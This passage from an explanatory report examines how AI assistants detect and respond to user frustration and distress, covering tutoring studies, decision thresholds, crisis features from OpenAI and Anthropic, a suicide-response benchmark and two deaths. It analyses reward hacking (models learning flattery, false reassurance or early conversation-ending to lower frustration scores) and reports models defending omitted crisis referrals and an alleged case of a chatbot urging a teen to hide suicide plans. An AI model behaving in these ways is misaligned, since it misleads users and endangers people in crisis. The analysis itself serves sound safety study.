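| Trained only on tutoring logs | Whether the signs of frustration carry over |
| Trained only on 100 labels from assistant users | How far a small amount of new data gets without tutoring logs |
| Trained on tutoring logs and the same 100 labels | Whether tutoring logs reduce the need for new labels |
| Language model that reads the conversation | How much the words reveal |
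| The same language model plus the tutoring detector's score | Whether the score adds anything to the words |

If 1,000 assistant users each gave one report and 20% were frustrated, the 200 frustrated users would be enough to estimate recall to within about 7 percentage points. A language group of 100 users would include only about 20 frustrated users, and the margin would be about 22 points, so comparisons between language groups would need a larger study.

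If the detector failed on an AI assistant, testing it on an LLM tutor would help explain why. If it also failed on the tutor, the change from scripted to open conversation would be a likely cause. If it worked on the tutor, the assistant's wider range of tasks and the lack of known answers would be more likely causes.

Interviews could help explain individual errors. A page about Ocumpaugh's research, *scaling qualitative data*, describes interviewing students when important but rare events occur. Similarly, when the detector and a volunteer's self-report disagree, researchers could ask the volunteer soon afterward what they had been trying to do.

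This experiment could not test whether distress detection carries over to AI assistants, because the tutoring labels don't cover distress. Researchers would have to collect distress labels separately, with a plan for helping any participant who turned out to be in danger.

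## When should an assistant act on frustration, and how?

An assistant should respond to frustration when it can do something about the cause. How sure it needs to be depends on the response. A faint suspicion justifies rechecking an answer, but not bringing in a human. Most of the experimental evidence comes from tutoring software, and it is mixed. Some students learned more when the software responded to their emotions, but the benefit depended on the student, the wording and the task.

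### Does frustration need a response?

In classrooms, boredom has looked like a bigger problem than frustration. Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2011), in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, studied three programs. In the United States, 28 undergraduates used AutoTutor. In the Philippines, 36 high-school students played a puzzle game and 140 used Aplusix, an algebra tutor. The researchers measured how much a state at one observation raised the chance of the same state at the next. Their measure, *L*, is built like kappa:

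*L* = (P(next state, given the previous one) − P(next state)) / (1 − P(next state))

If students are bored in 5% of observations, an *L* of 0.2 means that a bored student has a 24% chance of still being bored at the next observation. *L* ranged from 0.13 to 0.26 for boredom and from 0.06 to 0.12 for frustration. In Aplusix, bored students were also more likely than chance to be gaming the system at the next observation, while none of the 39 students who had shown frustration were.

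That comparison could easily miss gaming that follows frustration, because frustration was rare and observers returned to each Aplusix student only after three minutes, by which time a burst of guessing might have ended. An earlier study found more gaming among students who reported frustration on a questionnaire.

Studies disagree on how frustration relates to learning. *Detecting and Addressing Frustration in a Serious Game for Military Training* (DeFalco, Rowe and colleagues, 2017) cites one study that linked frustration to worse results, two that found no link, and the ASSISTments study by Pardos and colleagues, which linked it to better results.

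The length of an episode might explain the disagreement. In *Sequences of Frustration and Confusion, and Learning*, Liu and Pataranutaporn (2013) ran a detector on the logs of 85 students who used Cognitive Tutor Algebra for two lessons. They split the logs into 20-second clips and counted sequences of three consecutive clips. Students with more sequences in which the detector found frustration only in the middle clip improved more between a pre-test and a post-test (correlation 0.27), but this was only marginally significant after correction for the number of statistical tests.

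However, students with more of these brief episodes also had lower pre-test scores (−0.27), and their post-test scores were about the same as everyone else's. Students who know less at the start are likely to meet more obstacles, and they have more room to improve. Frustration could therefore accompany larger gains without causing them.

The evidence on long episodes is even weaker. Liu and Pataranutaporn's summary links them to poorer learning, and DeFalco and colleagues cite this research for the claim that a minute or more of frustration goes with worse results. But in the report's own tables, runs of three frustrated clips had a small, non-significant positive correlation with learning gains (0.17). These runs made up only 0.04% of the total, or about a dozen in the whole dataset, which is too few to show whether a minute of frustration does harm.

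Lack of progress may matter more than the emotion itself. *An Exploratory Study of Factors Indicative of Affective States of Students* (Guia, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2013) found that among students using SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database language, those whose frustration persisted needed more attempts per solved problem. *The Relationships Between Sequences of Affective States and Learner Achievement* (Rodrigo, Baker and Nabos, 2010) found that confusion broken up by periods of concentration went with better learning, while unbroken confusion went with worse results, possibly because the students were stuck.

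These findings don't justify an assistant ignoring its own mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite Mentis's argument that users' frustration is a concern only when something outside their control causes it, such as a program bug. A student may learn by persisting with a hard equation, but a user gains nothing when the assistant repeatedly adds up their invoices wrongly. The case for leaving frustration alone is therefore strongest when a person is using the assistant to learn and the subject itself causes the frustration.

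### Trials of responding to students' emotions

Affective AutoTutor responded to boredom, confusion and frustration with encouragement and empathy, which its animated character also expressed in its face and voice. D'Mello and Jensen describe a study that randomly assigned 84 learners to this version or to the ordinary AutoTutor for two 30-minute sessions. The affective version helped learners who knew little about the subject, but only in the second session. It was less effective for those who knew more. DeFalco and colleagues report that its developers warned about the timing of such responses, because more knowledgeable students might find them irritating.

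A trial of UNC-ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor, tested whether extra explanations help more when they are given in response to a student's uncertainty. Of the 72 students, some received extra explanations when the tutor detected that they sounded unsure of a correct answer, some received them at random moments, and some received none. The first group learned slightly more than the others, but the difference was not significant.

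DeFalco and colleagues tested responses to frustration in vMedic, the combat-medicine game, with a detector that used only the interaction log. To provoke frustration, they included two scenarios in which the patient died whatever the player did. When the detector flagged frustration, the game displayed a message, at most once per scenario. The researchers randomly varied the kind of message and gave 124 military cadets a 20-question test before and after they played.

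| Message | Cadets | Average gain in questions correct | Average number of times the detector fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to persist | 24 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Value of the training | 26 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Military identity | 26 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Neutral facts | 25 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| None | 23 | 0.4 | 6.7 |

Of the three kinds of motivational message, only encouragement to persist, such as "Difficult doesn't mean impossible", produced significantly more learning than neutral facts or no message. Messages about the value of the training may have suited some cadets but not others. Eight who scored low on a perseverance questionnaire improved by an average of 2.5 questions, while 18 who scored high did worse by 0.2. With so few cadets, this difference needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it.

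The next experiment did not reproduce the main result. DeFalco and colleagues planned to compare encouragement triggered by the log detector, by a posture detector, and by a fixed schedule. The posture detector never fired, so its group received no messages and served as an unplanned control. Learning did not differ significantly among the three groups (90 cadets in total).

This may have been a failed replication. But the second experiment also had three scenarios instead of five, so cadets had fewer reasons to be frustrated and saw fewer messages. The log detector also fired for nearly every cadet in two of the three scenarios, although observers never saw frustration in 38% of that group. The observers watched each cadet only some of the time and may have missed brief episodes. Even so, a detector that flags almost everyone can't target help any better than a fixed schedule can, and the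 scheduled messages arrived at about the same times as those the detector triggered.

### How sure does the assistant need to be?

The choice to act depends on the probability, *p*, that the user is frustrated in a way the response would help. If acting on a true case gains *B* and acting on a false one costs *C*, the expected result of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. That is better than doing nothing when

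*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The values below are purely illustrative. They count minutes gained or lost by the user and any employee involved.

| Response | Gain in a true case, *B* | Cost in a false case, *C* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the last answer | 2 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Ask a clarifying question | 4 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Escalate to a human | 10 | 15 | 60% |

A detector can be accurate enough to justify asking a clarifying question but not escalating. Suppose one flags 24 conversations and is right about 12 of them, so *p* is 50% for an average flag. Asking all 24 users a clarifying question would save 48 minutes (12 × 4) and waste 6 (12 × 0.5), a net gain of 42 minutes. Escalating all 24 conversations would save 120 minutes and waste 180, a net loss of 60.

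When several responses pass their thresholds, the assistant should compare them with each other as well as with doing nothing. At a probability of 65%, escalation is worth 1.25 minutes on average, but a clarifying question is worth 2.4. With these values, escalation is better only above about 71%. Asking first may also reveal whether the user needs a human, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

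The rule requires the probability that a user is frustrated, and a detector's score may not equal that probability. DeFalco and colleagues triggered messages at a score of 0.50, but that doesn't mean half of the cadets with that score were frustrated. A developer has to check the scores against a labelled sample in which frustration is as common as it is in normal use. If only 20% of messages that score around 0.50 come from frustrated users, the assistant should use 20% in the formula.

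*B* and *C* also vary. An experienced programmer may want only the corrected line of code, so a sympathetic paragraph could waste her time even when the detector is right. If *B* is negative, no level of certainty justifies the response. *C* tends to rise with repetition, because a third unnecessary question annoys people more than the first. If a user asks for a human, the assistant doesn't need to estimate frustration before offering one.

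### What can the assistant do?

The best response depends on what has gone wrong, which a frustration score doesn't reveal.

| Response | When it fits | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the error | The assistant can find its mistake | It adds up the invoices again and lists each amount | It announces a fix that it hasn't checked |
| Ask one question | The request has several plausible meanings | It asks whether "SHORTER" means one line or two | The user has already given the answer |
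| Change approach | The same method has failed repeatedly | It builds a failing formula one step at a time | It abandons a method that was nearly right |
| Admit a limit | It can't do what the user wants | It says that the clinic has no appointments after six | It gives up on something it could do |
| Offer a human | The task needs authority or access it lacks | It passes on a refund request with a summary | The user waits, then has to explain everything again |

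For the caller who keeps saying "after six", the system should search for evening appointments. If there are none, it should say so and offer a waiting list or a member of staff. Apologising again and suggesting 4 p.m. would repeat the failure. Asking her a question would probably make things worse too, because she has already stated her constraint three times.

An assistant should admit its limits more often than might seem necessary. If it keeps attempting a request it can't fulfil, it wastes the user's time, and each attempt gives the user reason to think the next might work.

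The assistant can give any of these responses without telling users that they seem frustrated. A correct total is useful whether or not the user was annoyed, but "You seem upset" can sound patronising to someone who was only typing quickly. DeFalco and colleagues followed similar reasoning in what they called "fail-soft" design, choosing messages that would do little harm if the detector was wrong.

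These responses suit problems with the task itself. If a message also suggests danger to the user or someone else, the assistant needs a different procedure, even if the message looks like an ordinary complaint.

### Is it better to repair the problem or soothe the user?

The most detailed evidence from conversations with a language model is about confusion, not frustration. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, analysed 16,851 exchanges between undergraduates on an AI course and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. A language model marked students as confused when they repeated a question, rephrased the same difficulty or made the same error again. In 1,718 cases, from 152 students, a student marked as confused received a reply and then sent another message.

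The researchers compared what happened after different kinds of reply:

| The tutor's reply | Next message suggested understanding | Next message showed confusion again |
|---|---|---|
| Included an example, comparison or analogy | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| Included none of these | 11.2% | 26.4% |
| Acknowledged difficulty or encouraged the student | 10.1% | 31.3% |
| Did neither | 11.9% | 25.1% |
| Was in the shortest quarter | 16.2% | 20.8% |
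| Was in the longest quarter | 6.1% | 30.1% |

After adjustment for the other two features, the odds of understanding were about twice as high when the reply contained an example, comparison or analogy, and about 20% lower for every extra 100 words. Encouraging language made no detectable difference to either outcome.

These results are correlations, and difficult problems could explain some of them. A student with a complicated bug might get a longer reply and remain confused however well the tutor wrote it. The result for examples is also based on few cases, since only 90 replies contained one and 19 of these were followed by apparent understanding. "Understanding" included moving to a new topic without further confusion, which a student might also do after giving up. Another 194 confused messages had no next message to examine because they were the last in their conversations.

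Sympathy may still improve how people feel. Sharmin and colleagues describe earlier research in which feedback with praise, encouragement and emojis reduced students' anger and loss of motivation compared with neutral feedback, but didn't necessarily improve their work. Experiments that predate chatbots based on language models also found that software could reduce users' frustration by offering emotional support. Someone who has just lost an hour's work benefits from feeling less angry, even if the work is still lost.

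An assistant can also combine repair with sympathy. In *Personalized Affective Feedback to Address Students’ Frustration in ITS* (2018), 188 students from three schools used a tutoring system that responded to frustration with messages about its cause. Instances of frustration per session fell significantly over two weeks. This supports using messages that address the cause, but a fall in frustration doesn't show that the students learned more.

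The cause an assistant gives for a user's frustration also matters. According to The Hechinger Report, Affective AutoTutor always attributed students' feelings to the material, never to a deficiency in the student. Its reply to a confused learner began, "Some of this material can be confusing." That is reasonable for a physics lesson, but if an assistant has misread a spreadsheet, blaming the spreadsheet would be evasive. Briefly apologizing for the specific mistake and then giving the corrected answer would be more honest and more useful.

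To find out how much an apology helps, a provider could randomly give users who have encountered a known error one of four replies: a correction, an apology, both, or the assistant's usual reply. Comparing users who got only a correction with those who got both would show what the apology adds when the problem has been solved. The provider should ask users how they feel and also check whether they got a working result, since an apology might make them feel better without affecting the result.

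### Why rewarding fewer signs of frustration could backfire

If a provider uses a frustration detector to train a model, the model could learn to flatter users, falsely reassure them or discourage complaints. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies, and training makes the replies that earn a higher reward more likely. If the reward rises when the user's next message looks less frustrated, fixing the user's problem is one way to earn it, but these other behaviors could earn it too.

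In an invented example, 100 users have a spreadsheet formula that fails on blank cells. With one model, they get an admission that the formula is wrong and a request to see the data. Thirty users reply with annoyance, but 80 end up with a working formula. With another model, they get praise for the question and a confident new version that hasn't been checked. Only 15 users reply with annoyance, because many don't notice the fault or decide not to argue, and 50 end up with a working formula. A reward that penalises visible frustration would favour the second model, even though it helped fewer people.

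This danger is plausible because the ratings of Claude conversations showed that users can like a reply that serves them badly. A model that learned to prevent complaints would also deprive users of a common way to get a better answer, since challenging Claude's reasoning usually led to something useful.

A model could also learn to exploit faults in the detector during training. If the reward came from the sentiment classifier that reacted to the booking system's own apologies, the model could improve its score by apologising less, even if its users felt no better. A detector that reads only the user's messages avoids this fault, but the model might still learn to end conversations early, because users who leave don't send angry replies.

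The tutoring trials show that fewer signs of frustration and better results don't always go together:

| Response tested | Emotion | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to discourage gaming, tested by Arroyo and colleagues in 2010 | Less frustration, more interest | No effect |
| Encouragement in the first vMedic trial | About as many detections of frustration | Improved |
| Scooter the Tutor, an interactive agent | Very similar with and without it | Improved in earlier research |

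DeFalco and colleagues describe the result from Arroyo and colleagues. *The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics* (Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues, 2012) compares students' emotions with and without Scooter. A developer who judged these three responses by frustration alone would have kept the one that didn't improve learning and rejected the two that did.

A provider should therefore judge a response by whether users got what they came for, using task outcomes and follow-up surveys. The detector can still help choose which conversations to examine, as long as its score isn't the measure of success.

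The fairest test would randomly assign flagged users to get either the new response or the assistant's usual reply. A third group should get the new response at random moments, as in the UNC-ITSPOKE trial, to show whether detecting frustration helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in task completion from 60% to 65%, a provider would need about 1,500 users in each group being compared, far more than the 23 to 26 cadets in each vMedic group.

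## When should an assistant act on distress, and what should it do?

An assistant should respond even to a faint sign of distress, but only in ways that do the user little harm if the sign is misleading, such as asking how they are or showing a helpline number. A provider needs strong evidence and a trained person's judgement before it tells anyone else about a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced several such measures, but no provider of a general-purpose assistant appears to have published data on whether users get help as a result.

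### Six responses, from least to most intrusive

Missing a crisis can lead to a death, whichever response the provider fails to make, so the responses differ mainly in the consequences of a false alarm.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | An unnecessary question | One ambiguous remark |
| Helpline banner | Brief irritation, and less attention to later banners | A message that touches on suicide or self-harm |
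| Safety plan | About five minutes, if the user accepts | The user's agreement |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages | Signs of serious risk in the conversation as a whole |
| Notice to a chosen contact or parent | Alarm, and the loss of a secret | A trained reviewer's judgement and, for adults, consent given in advance |
| Emergency services | Police or paramedics at the door | Immediate danger, confirmed by a trained person, and no gentler way to help in time |

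These requirements are judgements, because nobody seems to have measured the harms involved. The threshold rule for frustration is a poor guide here, because it seems to justify calling the police on the slightest suspicion whenever a life might be saved. A police visit doesn't always save a life, and other people who hear about it may stop confiding in chatbots.

*Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* describes a graded procedure of this kind for young people from sexual and gender minorities. Participants used their phones to rate their current suicidal urge from 0 to 10. Everyone saw a list of crisis resources. Those who answered 6 to 8 also saw a message about turning to a therapist, friend or relative. An answer of 9 or 10 alerted the staff, who promised to phone within 12 hours. If the staff couldn't reach the participant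 within two hours of trying, they notified an emergency contact.

These researchers knew whom to call, and the participants had rated their own risk. A chatbot provider often has no contact and has to infer the risk from the conversation. But the chatbot can ask the user about the risk directly, which is a good reason to start by changing its reply.

### What chatbots do after they recognise a crisis

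*DistressBench* tests replies in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. One user message appears in 299 of them, and nearly all the others have three. For each conversation, a clinician listed what a good reply should do, such as naming a particular crisis service, and weighted each criterion by importance. A language model drafted most of these lists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added many of their own. Rein and colleagues ran 25 models three times each, and three LLM judges decided by majority vote which criteria each final reply met.

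The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best model met 88.4%. Models were good at avoiding harm but much worse at giving practical help:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best result by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
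| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

De-escalation here means giving the user practical steps that reduce the distress, such as moving to a room where there are other people. Several models scored above 85% for compassion but below 50% for de-escalation, so a warm reply may contain few such steps. Models did hardly any better when the danger was more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on a plan.

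In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource action that the clinician had specified. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. The usual fault was generic or incomplete advice.

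Only 5.5% of the 200 offered no route. If every reply that met all the resource criteria offered one, no route was offered in about 2% of the recognised crises (35.3% × 5.5%). The scoring also somewhat overstated the problem, because the judges scored only the final reply. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several messages, the chatbot had offered a route earlier but left it out of that reply.

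The judges' majority vote was about as reliable as a clinician's verdict. It agreed with individual clinicians at a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. Clinicians agreed with each other on 89.5% of the criteria about resources but only 75.1% of those about recognising distress. The instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could just act on it.

The clinicians' agreement fell to near chance when they rated individual replies during a conversation. Kappa was about 0.03 for whether a reply was safe and 0.05 for whether they would send it. Rein and colleagues therefore withdrew their analysis of how conversations deteriorate from one turn to the next. Live systems have to decide after each message whether to act, and developers can't reliably train or test that decision with labels on which experts barely agree.

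Long conversations may be more dangerous than these short ones. In a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, testers tried to make a small Google model fail. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to agree with a user in crisis when it should have intervened. Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures because they wouldn't be trying to cause them.

Blocking the reply is not a safe alternative, because a user who has just lost their temper in a crisis could easily take an empty reply as rejection. In the researchers' tests, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts, including 34.2% of those at conversations with escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. The rate fell to 1.7% for the next version. The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the service they used to access the model had blocked the replies,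 and the Claude app may behave differently.

### Claude's banner and safety plan

Anthropic's classifier works separately from Claude, so its banner can provide a helpline number even when Claude's reply doesn't. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner shows helplines for the user's location from a directory maintained by ThroughLine, which checks such services. Users can dismiss the banner without consequences for their account.

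Anthropic accepts some false alarms because it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone, which is reasonable when the response is as mild as a banner. Once shown, the banner does not reappear for about two hours. This avoids constantly interrupting a novelist, but a user who got worse 20 minutes after dismissing the banner would depend on Claude's own reply.

The banner may also offer a safety plan, a short personal guide for getting through suicidal moments. Users write down their warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Koko, a nonprofit that builds mental-health tools, provides the form. It takes about five minutes, requires no account and gives Koko no access to the user's Claude conversations.

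Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel steadier, but the banner is most likely to appear when they are distressed. A chatbot could solve this by offering the plan again in a calmer conversation, if it remembered the earlier conversation.

Common Sense Media's *Claude* suggests that an assistant's caution after a user shows distress may not carry over to a new chat. Testers posed as teenagers on Claude, although Anthropic restricts the service to adults. When they signalled a crisis, a panel in the app let them call or text the US hotline 988, and Claude kept directing them to human help even when they pushed back. But when they opened a new chat, Claude often gave them information that it had earlier refused to give because of their suicidal remarks. The tests used Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models, and Anthropic has since released newer ones.

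### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI lets adult users choose someone whom it may alert if they appear to be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published in May, describes the procedure:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. Automated monitoring flags a conversation that suggests a serious risk of self-harm.
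3. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers find a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notice by email, text message or in the app. The notice gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcript of the chat.

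According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the user doesn't get the warning in step 3, no reviewer sees the conversation and the contact isn't notified. The warning gives users a chance to speak for themselves before anyone else does. It could also make them stop writing. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, a suicide-prevention expert at Johns Hopkins University, raised the possibility that users would switch to an account without a contact.

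Human review reduces mistaken notices to contacts but not mistaken warnings to users, because users are warned before the review. Suppose 120 of 1,000 automated flags are correct, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the others. OpenAI would then send 108 justified notices and 44 mistaken ones, so 71% of notices would be correct, compared with 12% of flags. But all 1,000 users, including the 880 who were not at risk, would already have learned that ChatGPT might alert their contact. Some of them might write less openly afterwards.

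Withholding the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the contact then can't tell how serious the danger is, such as whether the user mentioned a passing thought or a plan for that evening. OpenAI's sample notice therefore warns that the system may have misread the conversation, and tells contacts to call emergency services or a helpline if they fear for the user's immediate safety.

An hour could be too long for someone in immediate danger, and the contact might not see the message for several more hours. OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service, and ChatGPT still directs users to helplines and emergency services when appropriate.

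Users have to opt in, so OpenAI has their consent to contact someone, but the feature can't help people who never enrol. People who hide suicidal thoughts from everyone they know may be the least likely to name a contact. Wilcox also worries that a user could feel worse if their chosen contact ignores or declines the invitation.

### Parental alerts and emergency services

ChatGPT's parental alerts, which came before Trusted Contact, notify a parent or guardian when a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. An adult using Trusted Contact chooses someone they trust, but a teenager may not trust the parent who gets the alert. The alert could put the teenager in more danger if the distress comes from violence or rejection at home, though it could be the quickest way to get help if a caring parent doesn't know about the distress.

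Reviewers should therefore look for signs that home is unsafe before they alert a parent, and choose another source of help if they find any. The disputed outside test in which 450 prompts produced two alerts checked for missed cases. It did not measure how often parents get false alerts or how they react to real ones.

Contacting emergency services without the user's agreement is the most intrusive response. Neither Trusted Contact nor Claude's banner does this. A provider may not know exactly where the user is, and police who arrive after a false alarm can frighten the user and make them less willing to seek help again.

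Remote clinics have had to make similar decisions. One is MindSpot, an Australian service that assesses and treats anxiety and depression. *Procedures for risk management and a review of crisis referrals* (Nielssen, Dear and colleagues, 2015), written by MindSpot staff, describes the service's safety procedures and audits its urgent referrals of patients to local services. Those patients had signed up for an assessment and completed questionnaires about their distress. Most people who use a chatbot for recipes or homework have done neither, so a provider should have a trained person speak to the user before involving emergency services, unless waiting would be clearly more dangerous. Providers should also publish audits like MindSpot's.

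### Do people use the help they are offered?

The most relevant evidence comes from a trial that predates ChatGPT. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied Koko, then an app where people posted about their problems and supported one another. Classifiers and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All saw a list of crisis services, and half, chosen at random, also got a short automated intervention.

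The intervention began by asking people how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The others could choose from a list of reasons for their reluctance:

| Reason | Share of reluctant users |
|---|---|
| They only wanted someone to chat with | 53.1% |
| They feared a visit from the police | 42.5% |
| They felt their thoughts were too intense to share | 30.7% |
| They distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
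| They had no phone | 13.7% |

Users saw a few sentences in reply to each choice. For example, users who feared the police learned that under 1% of helpline calls lead to an emergency visit.

In the app's follow-up some hours later, 48.9% of those who had received the intervention reported using a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. By these figures, one more person used a service for every 11 who got the intervention. But only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up. If none of those who didn't answer had used a service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person for every 23.

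This is encouraging evidence for a cheap intervention, but it has important limits. The researchers relied on people's own reports and didn't measure whether the services helped. One of them co-founded Koko. Both groups saw the list of services, so the trial can't show whether a list or banner works by itself. The tool it tested also differs from the safety plan that Koko now provides for Claude users.

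In the trial, about a third of the flagged users denied being in crisis or said they had posted about someone else. Yet among those who said the system had misclassified them and later answered the follow-up, 40.7% reported using a crisis service. Some may have answered carelessly, but others may have been hiding a real crisis, so a chatbot should accept "I'm fine" politely and stay alert for further signs.

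A later Dutch trial of a similar intervention was less successful. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, studied visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little motivation to make contact. Some got a message tailored to their reason for not contacting the helpline, and others got general advice. Of the 772 people who completed the trial, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message used a direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got general advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tailored message did make people rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later.

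The two trials measured different things, since a person might ignore a link but call the next morning. They also addressed different doubts. The Dutch visitors' most common reason was that their problems weren't serious enough. Jaroszewski and colleagues had left out a similar reason because an automated message couldn't know whether the person was right. A chatbot might do better by asking what has been happening, but neither trial tested this.

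Cohen, Dobias and colleagues noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023) that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms automatically show them.

AI companies have done little to fill this gap. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but didn't say how many people had enrolled or how often it was used. Anthropic cites research that crisis counselling reduces distress, which supports offering helplines but doesn't show how many people call after seeing its banner. The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash counted how often users received crisis resources, but not how often they used them.

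### Does referral save lives or end the conversation?

Referring someone to a human may save their life, but a clumsy referral may end the only conversation in which they are willing to talk about suicide. Two deaths have shaped the dispute over referral.

Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025. Two months earlier she had told her parents she was suicidal, but she hid the depth of her distress from them and from her best friend. Her therapist didn't know she was suicidal. She was more open with ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. The log that her mother, Laura Reiley, shared with NPR shows that ChatGPT advised Rottenberg to see a professional, make a safety plan and call 988. It is unclear whether she called.

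Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships, and that "she might be alive today". But Rottenberg might have hidden the worst of it anyway. A single case can't settle this, but it shows that a chatbot can repeatedly give standard advice without getting a user to tell anyone else how bad things are. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had continued to improve ChatGPT's responses with help from mental-health experts.

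Reiley thinks her daughter ignored the advice because it came in long bulleted lists. *DistressBench* could encourage long replies, because they tended to score higher. The top model's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models. Some of the extra length came from useful content, but the test doesn't measure whether a person in crisis would read it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and kept discussing suicide with him while offering only perfunctory crisis resources. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep his plans hidden. According to Fortune (2025), they claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them.

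OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both sides' accounts come from court filings. They could both be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and undermine that advice in other messages. The number of referrals is therefore a poor measure of how well a chatbot protects someone.

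Both cases involve chatbots from 2024 and early 2025. Mental-health experts told NPR (2026) that general-purpose chatbots have become much safer since Rottenberg's death, but the experts still disagree about what a safe chatbot should do.

Those who favour quick referral argue that a chatbot can't give a person in danger the help they need. Wilcox says that someone who intends to die needs a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Common Sense Media criticises Claude for asking follow-up questions in sensitive conversations instead of quickly referring the user. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association adds that chatbot companies profit from keeping people engaged, which is a good reason to be suspicious when a chatbot prolongs a crisis conversation.

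The main argument against quick referral is that many people in crisis don't want it. More than half of the reluctant Koko users just wanted to chat, and many feared the police. If a chatbot answers them only with a hotline number, they may leave without calling it. If they expect the chatbot to alert someone, they may never mention suicide, and a detector can't flag what they don't write. Nobody appears to have measured how often either happens with an AI assistant.

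AI models also often defend leaving out referrals. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies beside another that met a criterion theirs had missed. When asked, models could usually identify which reply met the criterion, but they still preferred their own. Where the missing item was a crisis resource, 39.4% of their explanations included an explicit argument that leaving it out was right. The researchers note that only clinicians can settle which judgement is correct, and a model may also prefer its own style.

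A chatbot can refer someone to help and still talk with them. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they came and what had happened just before. She thinks ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do it. The Koko trial gives some support for asking about such barriers, although its messages were much simpler than a conversation.

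Wilcox suggests that companies work with services such as 988 so that a trained person can join the chat. This could suit people who want to talk but won't phone a stranger, because they could stay in the chat. The provider would need their consent and enough trained staff to reply within minutes.

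## What may a provider infer, store and share?

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act barely restricts looking for distress in typed messages, and California and New York require some providers to do so. Europe's general data-protection law and new American rules for children mostly determine what providers may do with the results.

### Why a wrong label can still do harm

A classifier might flag a novelist's draft of a suicide scene. If the flag only brings up a helpline banner, she can dismiss it and carry on. If the provider also stores "possible suicide risk" with her account, a reviewer may open the draft, or her ex-husband's lawyer may ask a court for the record in a custody dispute. She can't correct the label if she doesn't know it exists. In the earlier example of a detector with 99% specificity, about seven in eight such labels would be wrong.

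Stored labels can also help users and their families. Adam Raine's parents claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were, and stored labels could support a claim like theirs. Deleting every label protects users' privacy but also destroys possible evidence against the provider.

A company can profit even from inaccurate labels. If only 60% of the users it labels "lonely" are lonely, sending them all a late-night message could still increase average use. A frustration score could show which subscribers are about to leave. The company could then offer them a discount and charge full price to customers who are more patient.

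### Text and biometric data under the AI Act

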